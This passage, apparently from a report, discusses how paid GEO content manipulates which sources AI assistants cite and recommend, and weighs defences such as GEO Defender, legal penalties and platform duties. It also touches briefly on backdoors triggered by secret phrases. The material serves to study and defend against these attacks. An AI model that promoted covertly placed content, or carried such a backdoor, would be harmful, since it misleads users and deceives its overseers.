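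Levchenko and colleagues suggested that card networks could stop paying known spammers' banks. Discover's *How to stop spammers* mentions that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling, but that the idea raised concerns about civil liberties. One bank's parent company confirmed that it had dropped the customer involved. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing the banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much of their email didn't directly sell anything.

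Banks are unlikely to be the weak point in AI promotion. Most GEO clients in the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped sold ordinary goods and services, and a bank would have little reason to close a vitamin company's account for buying articles. The researchers' method of working out how hard each link in the chain is to replace could still help. A GEO firm can open a new account on a publishing platform in minutes, but it can't easily replace the few websites that an assistant cites most. If those websites checked who was paying for articles, GEO firms would have to publish in places that assistants seldom cite, where Liu and colleagues found that posts took longer to appear in answers.

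### Defences inside the assistant

Developers can also make their assistants harder to influence. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage defence called GEO Defender.

1. Before the assistant writes its answer, a small model ranks the pages that the search has found. Li and colleagues trained it to rank a page's original version, and another relevant page, above a version rewritten with a GEO method.
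2. The assistant then receives written advice on which sources to trust. Another model wrote this advice by comparing cases in which the defence had worked with cases in which it had failed.

In the tests, one of ten candidate pages had been rewritten with a GEO method. Without the defence, five assistants used the rewritten page as a source in 50.3% of answers on average. GEO Defender cut this to 6.2%. It also worked against four GEO methods that Li and colleagues had left out of its training.

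Simpler defences did badly. A filter for unpredictable text made almost no difference. A general warning about manipulated sources lowered GPT-5.5's use of the rewritten page from 45% to 36%, but it also lowered the model's use of the untouched pages. That use, compared with a test containing no rewritten page, fell from 90% to 72%.

The two stages of GEO Defender involve a similar trade-off. With GPT-5.5, the ranking model alone cut use of the rewritten page to 10% and kept use of untouched pages at 99%. Adding the written advice halved the remaining attacks but reduced use of untouched pages to 87%. An operator that cares about small, honest sources might reasonably use only the ranking model.

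The bigger problem is that the rewritten pages were faithful to the originals. Li and colleagues accept that optimization and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism, so their defence penalizes a truthful page for being polished. If an answer typically used three of the ten pages, an average page would appear in 30% of answers. The polished page, at 6%, would appear far less often than if nobody had touched it. *SafeGEO*'s evidence check targets false claims more directly, but it stopped far fewer of the attacks in its own tests.

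### Disclosure and the law

China has gone further than most countries in treating this kind of promotion as an offence. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that existing laws cover much of it. The advertising law deals with false or unidentifiable advertisements, and the law on unfair competition covers claims that mislead users or damage a rival's reputation. Fu Zhong, the former prosecutor, said the main test is whether the information is untrue, and false praise can be as illegal as false criticism.

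Proving a case is harder. The newspaper notes that the brand can blame its GEO firm, the GEO firm can say it merely optimized content, and the AI company can say it passively collected what was online. Lian added that an assistant's answers keep changing, which makes the manipulation hard to document and reproduce. AI companies could make cases easier to prove by saving a sample of their assistants' answers, along with the web pages they drew on.

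The number of fines also has to grow with the number of sellers. An expected penalty of $50 would deter the 5,000 sellers who expect to gain $200 from an attempt that costs $150. If their attempts were fake customer reviews, a one-in-1,000 chance of the maximum US fine, about $53,000, would be enough. With about 5,550 sellers trying, that means five or six maximum fines for every round of attempts in this one market. With a typical fine of $5,000, more than fifty fines would be needed. By mid-May 2026, there had been three cases in all under the FTC's review rule.

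Rules for platforms may work better than fines for individual sellers, since there are far fewer platforms. A duty like the UK's for websites that publish reviews could require AI companies to test their assistants for covert promotion and publish the results.

### Would honest companies suffer?

Any filter for promotion will flag some honest marketing. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 supplement pages are deceptive, and a filter flags 90% of those and 6% of the honest ones. It would flag 450 deceptive pages and 570 honest ones, so most of the flagged pages would be honest. An operator should not ban a company on that evidence, but it could reasonably give the flagged pages less weight until someone checks them. It should also publish how many honest and deceptive pages the filter flags. Google's tag for paid links is a good precedent, because it lets a company advertise openly without losing its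 place in the search results.

Better evidence supports the complaint that filtering favours large brands. In Ray's data, the well-known software companies got the recommendations even when a smaller company had written the cited page. People in China's news industry and universities have called for an official whitelist of sources that assistants would trust first, which could make it still harder for a new company to get noticed. Some of the small brands that buy GEO may have better products than the market leader.

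A laboratory test is a fairer signal than fame because a new company can pass one, but a test is harder to afford for a company that sells a hundred bottles a month than for one that sells a million. An operator could pay to test promising products from small makers. It should also check how often its assistant recommends a little-known product whose stated specifications are clearly better. If a new defence lowers that rate, some of the apparent reduction in manipulation comes from recommending good new products less often.

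Counting many weak adversaries doesn't have to draw attention away from catastrophic threats. Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money from large numbers of people, and he considers the traditional model appropriate where security has to be extremely high. A developer can use the traditional model, which assumes a determined attacker, to protect its model's weights, and count sellers when it protects its shopping and health answers. The supplement tests mainly need a pharmacist and some software, so they would take little time from the engineers who guard the weights.

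Records of who wrote and paid for training data could expose tampering by either a foreign government or a vitamin company. But testing a model with neutral questions about magnesium would not reveal a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, so a developer whose model passed every supplement test could still release a sabotaged coding agent.
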